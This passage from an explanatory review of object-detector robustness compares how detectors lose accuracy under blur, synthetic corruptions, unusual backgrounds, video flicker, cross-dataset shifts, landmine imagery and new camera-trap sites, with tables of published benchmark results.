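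Video frames were also less sharp than the stills, averaging 3.2 on a measure of edge strength compared with 4.4, so the researchers blurred the stills to match. Finally, they matched the "aspects" of the objects, meaning their viewpoints, poses and subtypes. For example, horses jumped hurdles in the VOC photographs but ran free in the YouTube videos. Keeping only aspects common to both sources left 551 objects in each set.

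| Differences removed so far | DPM gap on stills | R-CNN gap on stills | R-CNN gap on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box accuracy | 11.8 | 18.5 | 3.6 |
| and repeated samples | 8.1 | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| and motion blur | 5.1 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| and object aspects | not run | 2.0 | 1.5 |

In the table, each detector scores higher than the other on the type of image it was trained on, stills or video. After the first step, the gap on stills shrank mainly because the still-trained detector got worse as its training photographs lost variety, sharpness and useful poses. The experiment identifies what the photographs had that the video frames lacked, but matching the two sets is not a way to improve a detector. The steps are also cumulative, so a factor's apparent share of the gap depends on its place in the sequence. Bolya and colleagues criticised COCO's error analysis for the same weakness.

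Kalogeiton and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger pair of datasets from the ImageNet challenge, with 13,335 objects in each training set. The final gap was below 1.5 points on both test sets. This time, removing repeats did not change the gap on stills, because the 7,902 unique objects were enough to train a good detector. Repeated frames are probably a bigger problem in small datasets.

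Both detectors are now outdated. The R-CNN version used fixed features from an image classifier, whereas current detectors usually adapt their features to the detection task, so the gaps may be a different size for current detectors. The newer experiments below test blur, background and video effects on later models, but don't repeat this sequence of steps.

### Synthetic corruptions

A simpler design is to corrupt the test images in software. The objects and their boxes stay the same, so any drop in mAP comes from the corruption. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced COCO-C, which applies 15 corruptions to COCO's 2017 validation images, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Detectors may not be trained on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure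 how they handle unfamiliar ones.

The headline result is mean performance under corruption (mPC), a plain average over all 75 combinations. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides it by the score on clean images:

$$mPC = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s} \qquad rPC = \frac{mPC}{P_{clean}}$$

On COCO-C, $P_{c,s}$ is the mAP under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The standard detectors of 2019 kept roughly half to two-thirds of their clean score. *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an mPC of 54.9 for Plain-DETR, a detector that uses features from DINOv3. DINOv3 has up to 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. The paper's other figures imply a clean mAP of about 65.6, and so an rPC of about 84%, much higher than that of the 2019 detectors.

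| Detector | Clean mAP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, small backbone | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN, small backbone | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, largest backbone | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |
| Plain-DETR with DINOv3 (2026) | about 65.6 | 54.9 | about 84% |

The 2026 detector scores higher on corrupted images than the best 2019 detector did on clean ones. But it is not a typical detector for use in cameras. Chen and colleagues found that it took 2.73 seconds per image on an H100, a data-centre processor. Their method for improving robustness nearly doubled that time and added 0.085 points of mPC. The model's 1.7 billion training images probably included many blurred and noisy photographs, so the corruptions may not be new to it.

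The 2019 rows suggest that robustness depends more on the backbone, which turns an image into features, than on the head, which turns those features into boxes. A larger backbone raised Faster R-CNN by 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. Cascade R-CNN's more elaborate head added 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones.

rPC can be misleading on its own. Michaelis and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on COCO images repainted in the style of random paintings, to make it rely less on texture. Its rPC rose from 50.2% to 65.6%, yet it was worse on both kinds of image, with a clean mAP of 21.5 and an mPC of 14.1. Training on the original and repainted images together was more useful. It raised mPC to 20.4 and lowered clean mAP only to 34.6.

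mPC can hide poor performance under the one corruption that matters at a site, just as mAP can hide a failed class. Suppose a detector with a clean mAP of 40 scores 36 under each of fourteen corruptions and 6 under motion blur. Its mPC is 34 and its rPC is 85%, but on a camera bolted to a vibrating crane it would keep closer to 15% of its clean score.

Michaelis and colleagues compared the synthetic results with real driving video from the BDD100K dataset. A Faster R-CNN trained on clear-weather images scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. One trained on daytime images fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night. These losses are much smaller than the average loss of 50% on COCO-C, partly because many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road. The researchers see a connection between robustness to synthetic corruption and robustness to real conditions, since adding repainted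 images to the training data improved the results in rain, snow and darkness. But the comparison covers only three versions of one detector, and the version trained on repainted images alone kept slightly less of its daytime score at night than the ordinary version (70.0% against 71.7%).

The size of the pixel change a corruption causes is a poor guide to how much it harms detection. Fog alters the whole image but preserves local structure, while impulse noise changes a few pixels and hurts the detector badly. Across the corruptions on PASCAL VOC images, Faster R-CNN kept slightly more of its score under larger pixel changes (a correlation of 0.45), which is a problem for monitors that try to recognise image degradation.

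### The same object against another background

Sharp images can still show objects in places where they never appeared in the training photographs. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested this by editing COCO images. In one set of edits, they rotated, resized or moved a single object and used software to fill the hole it left. In another, they kept the objects and replaced the whole background with an artificial pattern or a photograph of another place.

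They ran five detectors, from the older Faster R-CNN to recent models such as YOLO26M and RF-DETR, and counted boxes with scores above 0.25. The table shows averages over the five detectors, with changes in boxes and misses relative to the original images.

| Edit | Share of mAP50 kept | Missed objects | False boxes | All boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object rotated | 0.57 | +93.5% | +6.1% | −30.2% |
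| Object shrunk | 0.81 | +106.2% | −17.9% | −18.9% |
| Solid-colour background | 0.95 | +13.3% | −41.4% | −15.8% |
| Soft noise background | 0.82 | +32.4% | −52.2% | −27.6% |
| Photograph of another place | 0.86 | +162.3% | −47.4% | −37.9% |

A detector can fail on an edited image by confusing the object with something else or by drawing no box for it. Zlotnikov and colleagues call the second failure suppression, and it was more common. mAP50 barely reflected it. On photographs of other places, YOLO26M kept 93% of its mAP50 while its misses rose by 158.6%. That increase is relative to the misses on the original images, so a detector that had missed 10 objects in 100 would now miss about 26.

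The researchers chose replacement photographs that contained no detectable objects, which probably also left fewer things to mistake for one. That would help explain the fall in false boxes. Replacing the background is a cleaner test of context than rotating or shrinking the object. The results of those two changes are hard to attribute to context, because an upside-down dog looks different on any background and a shrunken one has fewer pixels.

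Lowering the score threshold can recover a suppressed object only if the detector gave it a low-scoring box. On the dim camera in the previous section, dividing the threshold by ten brought back every detection. Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, however low its score. On the backgrounds least typical of the object, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%, while the average score of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the threshold recovered only part of the lost recall because many of the missed objects had no such box.

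"Typical" here has a numerical definition. For an object $o$ and a type of place $p$, the researchers counted how often the two occur together in a large collection of scene photographs and calculated

$$NPMI(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

The result is near 0 if the object appears about as often as chance would predict, and positive if it appears more often. Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens. The detectors did best in the middle of the range, where the share of objects with a usable box fell by 3.6%, compared with 9.9% on the most typical backgrounds. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of conditions, such as lighting and scale, for familiar places, and that pasted objects fall outside that range.

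Pasting could itself cause some of the failures, but the same trends appeared when the researchers changed the blending method. They also sorted 36,335 objects in unedited COCO images by how typical their surroundings were. Compared with the middle fifth, mAP50 was 23% to 35% lower in the least typical fifth and 6% to 14% lower in the most typical fifth. This comparison avoids pasting but is not a controlled experiment, because the fifths may also differ in object size, crowding and class.

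Adding about 11,000 edited images (roughly 9%) to the training set of a YOLO detector also reduced misses on ordinary images by 8.9% to 21.1%, depending on the type of edit. ContextShift also reveals differences between detectors that had similar results on COCO-O, a collection of drawings and other unusual images on which all five lost about half of their mAP.

### Neighbouring frames and the camera's own settings

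A detector's output can flicker even when nothing in the video seems to change. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, picked one frame from each of 1,109 videos and collected up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Human reviewers discarded any neighbour that looked different because of movement, blur or a new background. The researchers then replaced each original frame with the neighbour on which the detector did worst, and recalculated mAP.

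| Detector | Original frames | Worst neighbours | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, smaller backbone | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, larger backbone | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 |
| R-FCN, larger backbone | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 |

Some errors were wrong class names, such as a fox that was labeled a sheep a few frames later. The boxes were unstable too. When the researchers ignored class names and graded only the boxes, mAP still fell by 10.6 to 12.4 points.

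These figures describe the worst of about 20 frames, and results on an average frame would be much better. A detector that failed independently on 1% of frames would fail on at least one frame in a set of 20 about 18% of the time. Real failures are not independent, but the example shows how strict the measure is. Shankar and colleagues discuss a study of classifiers in which a looser measure gave a loss of only about 3%.

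Robustness to synthetic damage did not transfer well to this problem. Shankar and colleagues tested image classifiers trained with added noise, blur or JPEG compression and found a median drop of 15.6 points, compared with 15.0 for an ordinary classifier. A good COCO-C score may therefore be weak evidence that a detector is steady from frame to frame.

Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, examined the camera as a possible cause of the fluctuations. They pointed security cameras at a motionless scene of model cars and people and counted the correct YOLOv5 detections in each frame. They then measured the largest change in that count between consecutive frames, as a share of the objects in the scene. The change was 17.4% with compressed video under a fluorescent lamp. Using uncompressed frames lowered it to 13.0%, and then switching to a flicker-free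 lamp lowered it to 8.7%.

After eliminating motion, compression and flicker, Paul and colleagues suspected that the remaining changes came from the camera's automatic exposure and gain (amplification of the image signal), which the camera keeps adjusting to make the video look smooth to people. They couldn't see the values used for each frame, but they could limit their range. When they cut the maximum exposure time from 1/4 to 1/120 of a second, the largest change fell from 13.0% to 8.7%.

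That is weak evidence for the explanation, and Paul and colleagues describe the validation as partial. The percentages would fit a scene of 23 objects, which would make the improvement a drop from three objects to two in the single worst pair of frames. Random sensor noise also differs between frames, and the experiment had no run with exposure and gain completely fixed. The statistical tests compare the average number of detections under each setting, not how much that number fluctuates. The evidence for the effects of compression and flicker comes from similarly small changes.

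On a real traffic video with 29 objects to follow, a tracking program assigned 157 identities, because it started a new one whenever the detector lost an object and found it again. After the researchers retrained the last layer of YOLOv5 on 34,000 video frames from other sites, the program assigned 94. Those frames also covered new places and weather, so the improvement can't be attributed to camera settings alone. An intruder alarm that needs only one detection can still work if the detector misses an object in one frame, but a visitor count based on these identities would be more than three times the true number even after retraining.

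### From causes to a particular feed

Because the researchers control what changes, these designs can establish that a factor causes errors. An operator also needs to know how often the factor occurs on the camera. If $r_k$ is the detector's recall under condition $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of the feed's objects that appear under it, recall on the whole feed is

$$r_{feed} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Experiments can estimate $r_k$ if the artificial condition resembles the real one, but they cannot estimate $w_k$. Suppose a detector's recall is 90% by day, 60% at night and 30% in fog. In a car park where these conditions account for 80%, 19% and 1% of the people, its overall recall is 84%. In a harbour where the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the same detector with the same recall in each condition has an overall recall of 69%. COCO-C gives all 75 of its conditions equal weight, a mix that no real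 camera has.

Conditions can also occur together. A detector that keeps 70% of its recall at night and 60% in fog might keep 42% on a foggy night if those fractions multiply, but testing night and fog separately can't confirm that they do. Testing every pair of COCO-C corruptions at every combination of severities would take 2,625 runs through the validation set, and would still leave out changes in background and camera settings.

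An operator can partly estimate the shares for lighting and weather from site records. But $w_k$ is a share of objects rather than hours. A weather log shows how long fog lasted, but the operator also needs to know how many people crossed the yard during it.

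## Test sets gathered from other sources

A new camera usually changes many things at once, and test sets from other sources reproduce this more closely than controlled experiments do. A researcher runs a trained detector on images collected elsewhere or for another purpose. The resulting drop in mAP includes the effect of differences that nobody thought to simulate. But the drop doesn't show which difference caused the errors, and part of it may occur because the two groups of annotators labelled their images differently.

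### COCO-O: familiar objects in unusual forms

In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched the web for COCO's 80 classes in six unusual forms, which they call domains, using queries such as "cartoon + dog + car". The resulting test set has 6,782 images with 26,624 labelled boxes. They ran more than 100 detectors on it. An ordinary Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 37.4 on COCO and averaged 16.4 over the six domains, a loss of 56%.

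| Test images | Number of images | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 5,000 | 37.4 | 45.6 |
| Weather | 961 | 25.1 | 37.8 |
| Paintings | 954 | 23.3 | 35.9 |
| Handmade objects (origami, toys) | 961 | 16.3 | 24.0 |
| Cartoons | 1,996 | 13.9 | 22.1 |
| Tattoos | 918 | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| Sketches | 992 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Average of the six domains | | 16.4 | 24.9 |

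Only the weather images, which show objects in rain, snow and fog, resemble what an outdoor camera records. The ordinary Faster R-CNN kept 67% of its COCO score on them, but only 26% on sketches. The average gives all six domains equal weight, although five of them are barely relevant to a car park. Even the weather score does not predict how well a detector will work in a car park, because people chose to take and post those photographs, while a fixed camera records whatever passes.

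A lower score can also mean that the new images are harder for any detector, whatever its training data. Mao and colleagues checked one possible reason, that COCO-O has about 5% more single-object images than COCO, but deleting some of these images barely changed the scores. They did not train a detector on images from the six domains, which would have shown how high a score is achievable there.

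### Effective robustness

Detectors that do better on COCO tend to do better on COCO-O too, so a higher COCO-O score doesn't by itself mean that a detector copes better with the shift. To account for this, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 older detectors and measured how far other detectors lie above or below it. They call this distance effective robustness (ER):

$$ER = mAP_{COCO\text{-}O} - 0.45 \times mAP_{COCO}$$

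For the ordinary Faster R-CNN, the line predicts 0.45 × 37.4 = 16.83. The detector's average before rounding is 16.42, so its ER is −0.41 and it does about as well as expected from its COCO score.

The table compares it with several other detectors. DETR is an early transformer-based detector, and CenterNet2 is a conventional one with a high COCO score. GLIP-L was trained on images paired with text, and EVA uses a very large pretrained backbone. The last row is the Plain-DETR model from the previous section, which uses DINOv3 features. Chen and colleagues report its COCO-O score and ER, which together imply its COCO score.

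| Detector | COCO | COCO-O predicted by the line | COCO-O | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.8 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 18.9 | 17.1 | −1.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 20.5 | 24.9 | +4.3 |
| CenterNet2 | 56.1 | 25.2 | 29.5 | +4.3 |
| GLIP-L | 51.4 | 23.1 | 48.0 | +24.9 |
| EVA | 64.2 | 28.9 | 57.8 | +28.9 |
| Plain-DETR with DINOv3 (2026) | about 65.6 | 29.5 | 66.3 | +36.7 |

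Among the older detectors, each additional point on COCO was associated with about 0.45 more on COCO-O, so a COCO ranking gives some indication of performance on images from another source. This linear trend is also a useful baseline for new designs. DETR beat the ordinary Faster R-CNN by 4.6 points on COCO but by only 0.7 on COCO-O, and its negative ER reflects this shortfall.

The trend can't reliably predict a detector's score on a particular camera. Its slope depends on the mix of domains. On the weather images alone, for example, Faster R-CNN scored 0.67 times its COCO score rather than 0.45 times. The trend also doesn't hold for detectors unlike the 11 it is based on. For example, CenterNet2 leads GLIP-L by 4.7 points on COCO but trails it by 18.5 on COCO-O.

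A change that raises the COCO score does not always help elsewhere. When Mao and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a more elaborate stage for combining features (NAS-FPN), its COCO score rose by 0.6 but its COCO-O score fell by 1.3. They also found that longer training showed no trend towards greater robustness, and they suspect that the COCO points it adds may reflect overfitting to the COCO test set. Replacing the backbone with PVTv2-B2 added 8.5 points on COCO-O, while the best of four alternative heads added 2.2. Michaelis and colleagues found a similar pattern with synthetic corruptions.

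ER is easy to misread. The formula has no constant term, so ER is positive whenever a detector keeps more than 45% of its COCO score. ER is also measured in points, so detectors that keep the same share of their COCO scores can have different ERs. A detector that keeps 50% has an ER of 1.5 if it scores 30 on COCO and 3.0 if it scores 60. Detectors with the same ER can also differ in accuracy. CenterNet2 and the Faster R-CNN with the better backbone both have an ER of 4.3, but CenterNet2 scores 4.6 points higher on COCO-O.

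GLIP-L's ER needs extra caution. Mao and colleagues describe GLIP as a zero-shot detector, meaning it can work from class names without training on the dataset in question. If it was tested on COCO this way, the formula compares its results on two unfamiliar test sets, because COCO was new to it too.

EVA led the 2023 rankings, in which the best detector without extra training data had an ER of only 7.9. Plain-DETR with DINOv3 has since reached 66.3 mAP on COCO-O, slightly more than its implied score on COCO. This doesn't prove that the shift has no effect on it, since the two test sets may not be equally hard, but detectors clearly no longer have to lose half their score. Detectors that are practical for a camera have not caught up. The five that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested still lost about half of their mAP on COCO-O.

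### Different names or different images

COCO-O uses COCO's class list, but most datasets have their own, so a detector can draw a correct box and give it a name that the test set doesn't use. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the performance drop between datasets comes from differing class names. They trained Faster R-CNN separately on four datasets and tested each version on all four. COCO (80 classes) and Objects365 (365 classes) contain everyday scenes. Cityscapes (8 classes) and BDD100K (10 classes) contain street scenes filmed for driving research.

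People can see the differences between these datasets. Chakraborty and colleagues showed 78 participants pairs of images and asked whether both came from the same dataset. The participants were right 84% of the time.

The researchers scored each detector in two ways. Closed-label scoring counts only the classes that both datasets share. Open-label scoring keeps the predicted boxes but replaces each predicted name with the closest name in the test dataset, if the two are similar enough according to CLIP, a model trained to match text with images. For example, a detector that labels someone "cyclist" could get credit in a dataset that uses "rider".

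In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the closed-label mAP and the second is the open-label mAP, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The diagonal cells have one figure because training and test names are the same.

| | COCO | Cityscapes | Objects365 | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.376 | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.286 / 0.322 | 0.019 / 0.038 |
| Cityscapes | 0.206 / 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.268 / 0.296 | 0.275 / 0.287 |
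| Objects365 | 0.046 / 0.082 | 0.020 / 0.032 | 0.198 | 0.102 / 0.124 |
| BDD100K | 0.131 / 0.160 | 0.025 / 0.040 | 0.103 / 0.132 | 0.298 |

Chakraborty and colleagues are inconsistent about how to read this grid. Their headings label the columns as training sets and the rows as test sets, but their discussion treats the rows as training sets. They also name opposite directions as the worst in the abstract and the conclusion. The headings are probably right, because they agree with a later table that gives 0.268 for training on Objects365 and testing on Cityscapes. Any claim about which dataset is better to train on depends on which reading is correct.

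Under closed-label scoring, the four diagonal scores, for detectors tested on the same dataset they were trained on, average 0.319. The other twelve, for unfamiliar datasets, average 0.125, which is 61% lower. The diagonal score is the highest in every row and in three of the four columns. In the fourth, Objects365, two scores exceed the diagonal score of 0.198, which averages over all 365 classes, while the others in the column cover only shared classes.

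Open-label scoring raises the average of the twelve cross-dataset scores from 0.125 to 0.148, which closes about 12% of the gap. No single score rises by more than 0.036. Differences in label names therefore appear to account for a small part of the loss.

The rest isn't purely visual, because datasets can also differ in how tightly annotators draw boxes, in object sizes and in scene layout, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out. Matching names doesn't correct for these differences, and it can give credit for a wrong answer if two different objects have similar names. The open-label figures are also somewhat uncertain. In a separate check of the similarity threshold, Chakraborty and colleagues give 0.475 for Objects365 to Cityscapes, but their main grid has 0.296 or 0.032 for that pair, depending on how you read the grid.

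The two driving datasets have nearly the same classes, and BDD100K includes all eight from Cityscapes. Transfer still worked in only one direction, with a score of 0.275 one way and 0.025 the other. BDD100K has much more varied conditions than Cityscapes, including night, rain and snow.

### One shift, nine families of detectors

All of the results in that grid come from one detector design. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the shift fixed and compared 35 versions of nine detector families. The detectors had to find landmines lying on the ground in images of two types of inert or imitation mines. The training images and one test set came from Italy, in separate folders of video frames. The other test set came from the United States and had different vegetation, slopes, viewing distances and mine colours.

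| Detector | mAP50, Italy | mAP50, US | Share kept | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 0.908 | 0.470 | 52% | 0.847 | 0.397 | 0.459 |
| YOLO-Worldv2-X | 0.893 | 0.513 | 57% | 0.793 | 0.386 | 0.520 |
| RF-DETR-L | 0.880 | 0.799 | 91% | 0.805 | 0.675 | 0.883 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.851 | 0.723 | 85% | 0.750 | 0.599 | 0.785 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.809 | 0.222 | 27% | 0.749 | 0.215 | 0.614 |
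| D-FINE-L | 0.777 | 0.569 | 73% | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.941 |

YOLOv12-S had the highest mAP50 in Italy of all 35 versions. A team that chose it for that reason would have found 40% of the mines in the US images. RF-DETR-L, which scored 2.8 points lower in Italy, found 68%.

Lekhak and colleagues set each detector's confidence threshold on Italian validation images and kept it for the US test, so the recall and precision figures show how a detector performs when a team reuses its old threshold in a new place. D-FINE-L's precision hardly changed, from 0.939 to 0.941, while its recall fell from 0.726 to 0.537. Someone who checked only its detections would have missed the problem, because the share of false detections did not rise even though the detector missed more objects.

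The reason for the differences between families is unclear. Larger models were not consistently better. For example, the medium version of YOLOv8 scored slightly higher in the US than the largest (0.486 against 0.480). The best detector, RF-DETR-L, and the worst, RT-DETR, are both transformer-based. The broad pretraining of RF-DETR's backbone, DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, may have helped, but Faster R-CNN kept 85% of its score without such a backbone. The detectors also processed images at different sizes, and Lekhak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of any component.

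The ranking might not hold elsewhere. The US set has 4,436 images but only ten folders of video frames, so it contains far fewer independent scenes than images. The researchers also used a single random seed for all training runs.

The two test sets differ in difficulty as well as in country. About 81% of the US images contain a mine, compared with 27% of the Italian ones. The smaller share of empty frames favours the US scores and may hide part of the drop in performance. RF-DETR-L's mAP over ten IoU thresholds was almost the same in both countries, at 0.631 and 0.623, even though its mAP50 fell by 8.1 points. Its average AP at the stricter thresholds must therefore have held steady or risen, perhaps because the US mines were easier to outline.

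An error in the earlier release of the dataset had made the shift look much worse. The US labels had the class numbers for the two mine types swapped, so a correct detection counted as the wrong class. Five YOLOv8 models trained on the old labels averaged an mAP50 of 0.101 on the US images. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the numbers and rescored the same detections, the average rose by about 25 points, to 0.350. With fully revised labels for training and testing, a large gap remained, with an average of 0.429 in the US and 0.875 in Italy.

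### Small and specialised datasets

Many teams have far fewer images than the 22,756 in the landmine training set, or want to detect things that COCO doesn't include. *Roboflow100-VL* covers these cases with 100 datasets from a website where people share computer-vision projects. The datasets include X-rays, aerial photographs, and images of factory defects and sports. Together they have 564 classes, and each dataset has about 1,640 images on average.

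The benchmark compares several amounts of training. Open-vocabulary detectors, which take class names as text, can start with no examples, and GroundingDINO was the best of these. The table shows mAP averaged over all 100 datasets, from results published in 2025.

| Training on each dataset | Detector | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None, class names only | GroundingDINO | 15.7 |
| None, class names only | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 |
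| Ten examples per class | YOLOv8s | 23.4 |
| Ten examples per class | GroundingDINO | 33.3 |
| 10% of the training images | YOLOv8m | 41.7 |
| All training images | YOLOv8n | 54.9 |
| All training images | LW-DETRm | 59.4 |

Ten examples per class doubled GroundingDINO's score. It beat YOLOv8s by about 10 points, so broad pretraining did help it learn from so few examples. But a small YOLO model trained on the full training set scored much higher than either. The gap between ten examples and full training was widest for medical images, where GroundingDINO scored 2.1 without examples and 17.9 with ten per class, and LW-DETRm scored 52.5 with full training.

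Detectors quickly improved at learning from few examples. In a 2025 competition on 20 of the datasets, the winning team scored 50.1 with ten examples per class, compared with 33.3 for GroundingDINO on the same subset. The team had first trained its detector on five million web images and another million examples labelled with the help of a language model.

Low scores without examples can reflect unfamiliar class names rather than unfamiliar images. The benchmark's makers deliberately chose datasets with obscure class names, such as the finger-joint abbreviations "DIP" and "MCP", and with names that depend on context, such as "block" in volleyball. GroundingDINO scored 49.2 on an older collection from the same website, which had more common classes. Written instructions that explained the classes raised the score of Qwen 2.5-VL, a model that handles both text and images, from 5.4 to 7.4, but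 lowered Gemini's from 13.3 to 6.1.

Scores for these general-purpose models also depend heavily on the test procedure. Some earlier results came from prompts that listed only the classes present in each image, which prevents many false alarms. On the older collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9 with these prompts and 33.7 when the prompt listed every class. The operator of a live camera can't use such prompts without knowing in advance what will be in the frame. Gemini and Qwen also don't always supply confidence scores, so the evaluators gave boxes without one a score of 1. This probably lowers their results, because AP depends on ranking boxes by confidence.

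Gains on COCO predicted gains on these datasets poorly. From YOLOv8n to YOLOv11m, the COCO score rose by 14.1 points, from 37.4 to 51.5, while the average over the 100 datasets rose by only 1.6. A team with a small dataset should therefore not expect much from a newer or larger YOLO just because it has a better COCO score.

Small differences on a single dataset may be due to chance. When the researchers trained YOLOv8n ten times with ten examples per class, changing only the random seed, the standard deviation on a single dataset averaged 2.3 points. Averaging over all 100 datasets reduced it to 0.2. Someone who tries two detectors once each on one small dataset could easily pick the wrong one by chance.

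Each dataset's training and test images come from the same project, so 59.4 is an in-distribution result, and none of these scores measures performance on a new camera. Accuracy can be much lower on unfamiliar data. For landmine detection, Lekhak and colleagues cite an earlier drone study in which accuracy was 99.3% on a partly withheld test set and 71.5% on one withheld completely.

### Pretraining on web images

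The results for large pretrained models could suggest that unfamiliar images will soon stop being a problem. GLIP-L, EVA and Plain-DETR with DINOv3 all did far better on COCO-O than the trend among older detectors predicted, and RF-DETR-L had the smallest drop on the landmine images. Pretraining on a huge variety of images probably exposes a backbone to fog, darkness and drawings before detection training starts.

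Pretraining on image and text pairs did not give the same protection everywhere. YOLO-Worldv2, an open-vocabulary detector, had this pretraining before Lekhak and colleagues trained it on the Italian mines. Its four versions kept between 47% and 57% of their mAP50 in the US, about the same as many ordinary YOLO models. Training on one small source may have erased some of the broad knowledge it gained in pretraining, or the pretraining may have included little that resembled a mine in grass. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

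Large-scale pretraining also makes it harder to know whether a test image is new to the model. Mao and colleagues, who found the COCO-O images through web search engines, warn that the best detectors on COCO-O may do well because they saw similar images in training. DINOv3's training images probably included many cartoons, sketches and snowy streets, even if they included no exact copies of COCO-O images.

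For an operator, this kind of exposure is an advantage. A model trained on a million foggy photographs may well detect people better in fog, even if the test was unfair to other models. But when a model has already seen pictures similar to those in COCO-O, a high score is weak evidence of how it will perform in conditions that few people photograph and post online, such as a loading dock at night seen through a scratched plastic dome.

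*Roboflow100-VL* makes the related point that some images will always be outside a model's training data, because their owners keep them off the internet or they are newer than the model. But its own 100 datasets came from a public website. Newer versions of Gemini scored higher on them than older ones, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the gain came from better general ability and how much from training on similar images. Private footage recorded after the model's training ended is a cleaner test, as long as nobody has put it online.

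## Field studies of fixed cameras at new sites

Ecologists regularly put up camera traps in new places and need software to sort the images. A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when it senses movement or heat. Many projects share their labelled images, so researchers can run a held-out camera test, in which they train a model on images from some cameras and test it only on images from others. This is closer to an operator's situation than a test on photographs that people chose to take and post.

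### Why random splits flatter a fixed camera

Random splits are as misleading for camera traps as for video, because one animal's visit typically triggers a burst of nearly identical frames. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, adds that a fixed camera photographs the same background for months or years. Suppose each visit produces three frames and a team randomly assigns 90% of all frames to the training set. Each test frame then has a 99% chance (1 − 0.1²) that at least one other frame from the same visit is in the training set.

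Keeping each burst in one split prevents these near-copies across splits, but images in different splits can still share a background. A model can still learn that a grey shape beside a certain tree is usually a deer, which doesn't help at a camera without that tree. Fergus grouped UK images by camera identifiers and visual similarity, and assigned each whole group to training, validation or testing. A later check found no near-copies across the splits, but 16% to 18% of the validation and test images still shared a camera view with a training image.

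Detectors often score well on images from familiar cameras. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus and Stephens, 2026) reports a false-negative rate of 0.17% for a free detector of UK mammals and birds. The test images came from the same pool of sites and cameras as the training images, and the researchers leave testing at new sites to future work.

Images from another organisation may already be in a system's training data. For an outside test of a UK system, Fergus took 21,640 images from MammalWeb, a citizen-science archive, and compared the files with the training archive. He found that 1,039 were exact copies of images in the training archive, and they came from 25 of the 51 contributors. Fergus removed every sequence that contained a copy, but this check can't find copies that someone has resized or saved again.

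### Recognition in Terra Incognita

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), the best-known test on held-out cameras, separates finding an animal from naming it. The paper uses 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, with ten locations for training, nine for testing and one for validation. At the ten training locations, they trained on images from even days of the month and tested on images from odd days, so both sets covered the same seasons.

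Their classifiers identified the animal from the whole image or from a crop around it. Their detectors were two versions of Faster R-CNN. The table shows accuracy for the classifiers and mAP50 for the detector with the ResNet-101 backbone. The other detector had similar results.

| Task | Seen locations | New locations | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal, whole image | 80.9 | 59.0 | 115% |
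| Name the animal, cropped | 91.9 | 80.4 | 140% |
| Detect, each frame separately | 77.1 | 70.2 | 30% |
| Detect, most confident box in a sequence | 84.8 | 84.1 | 4.5% |

Finding animals transferred to new locations much better than classifying them did. The detector lost about 7 points when scored per frame, while the whole-image classifier lost 22. Cropping out most of the background raised accuracy at both familiar and new locations, but the classification error still more than doubled at new ones. Most detectors in use have to both find and classify objects, so one that has to tell a courier from a resident could lose more accuracy at a new site than one that only has to find people.

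The last row uses sequences of one to five frames taken about a second apart. A sequence counted as correct if its most confident box fitted an animal, and by that measure performance was less than one point lower at the new locations. An alarm that needs only one good detection per visit might therefore work almost as well after a move to a new camera. But the measure doesn't count a second animal in the same sequence, and false alarms remain a problem. Beery and colleagues report a precision of only 1% at a recall of 95%, or 99 false boxes for each correct one.

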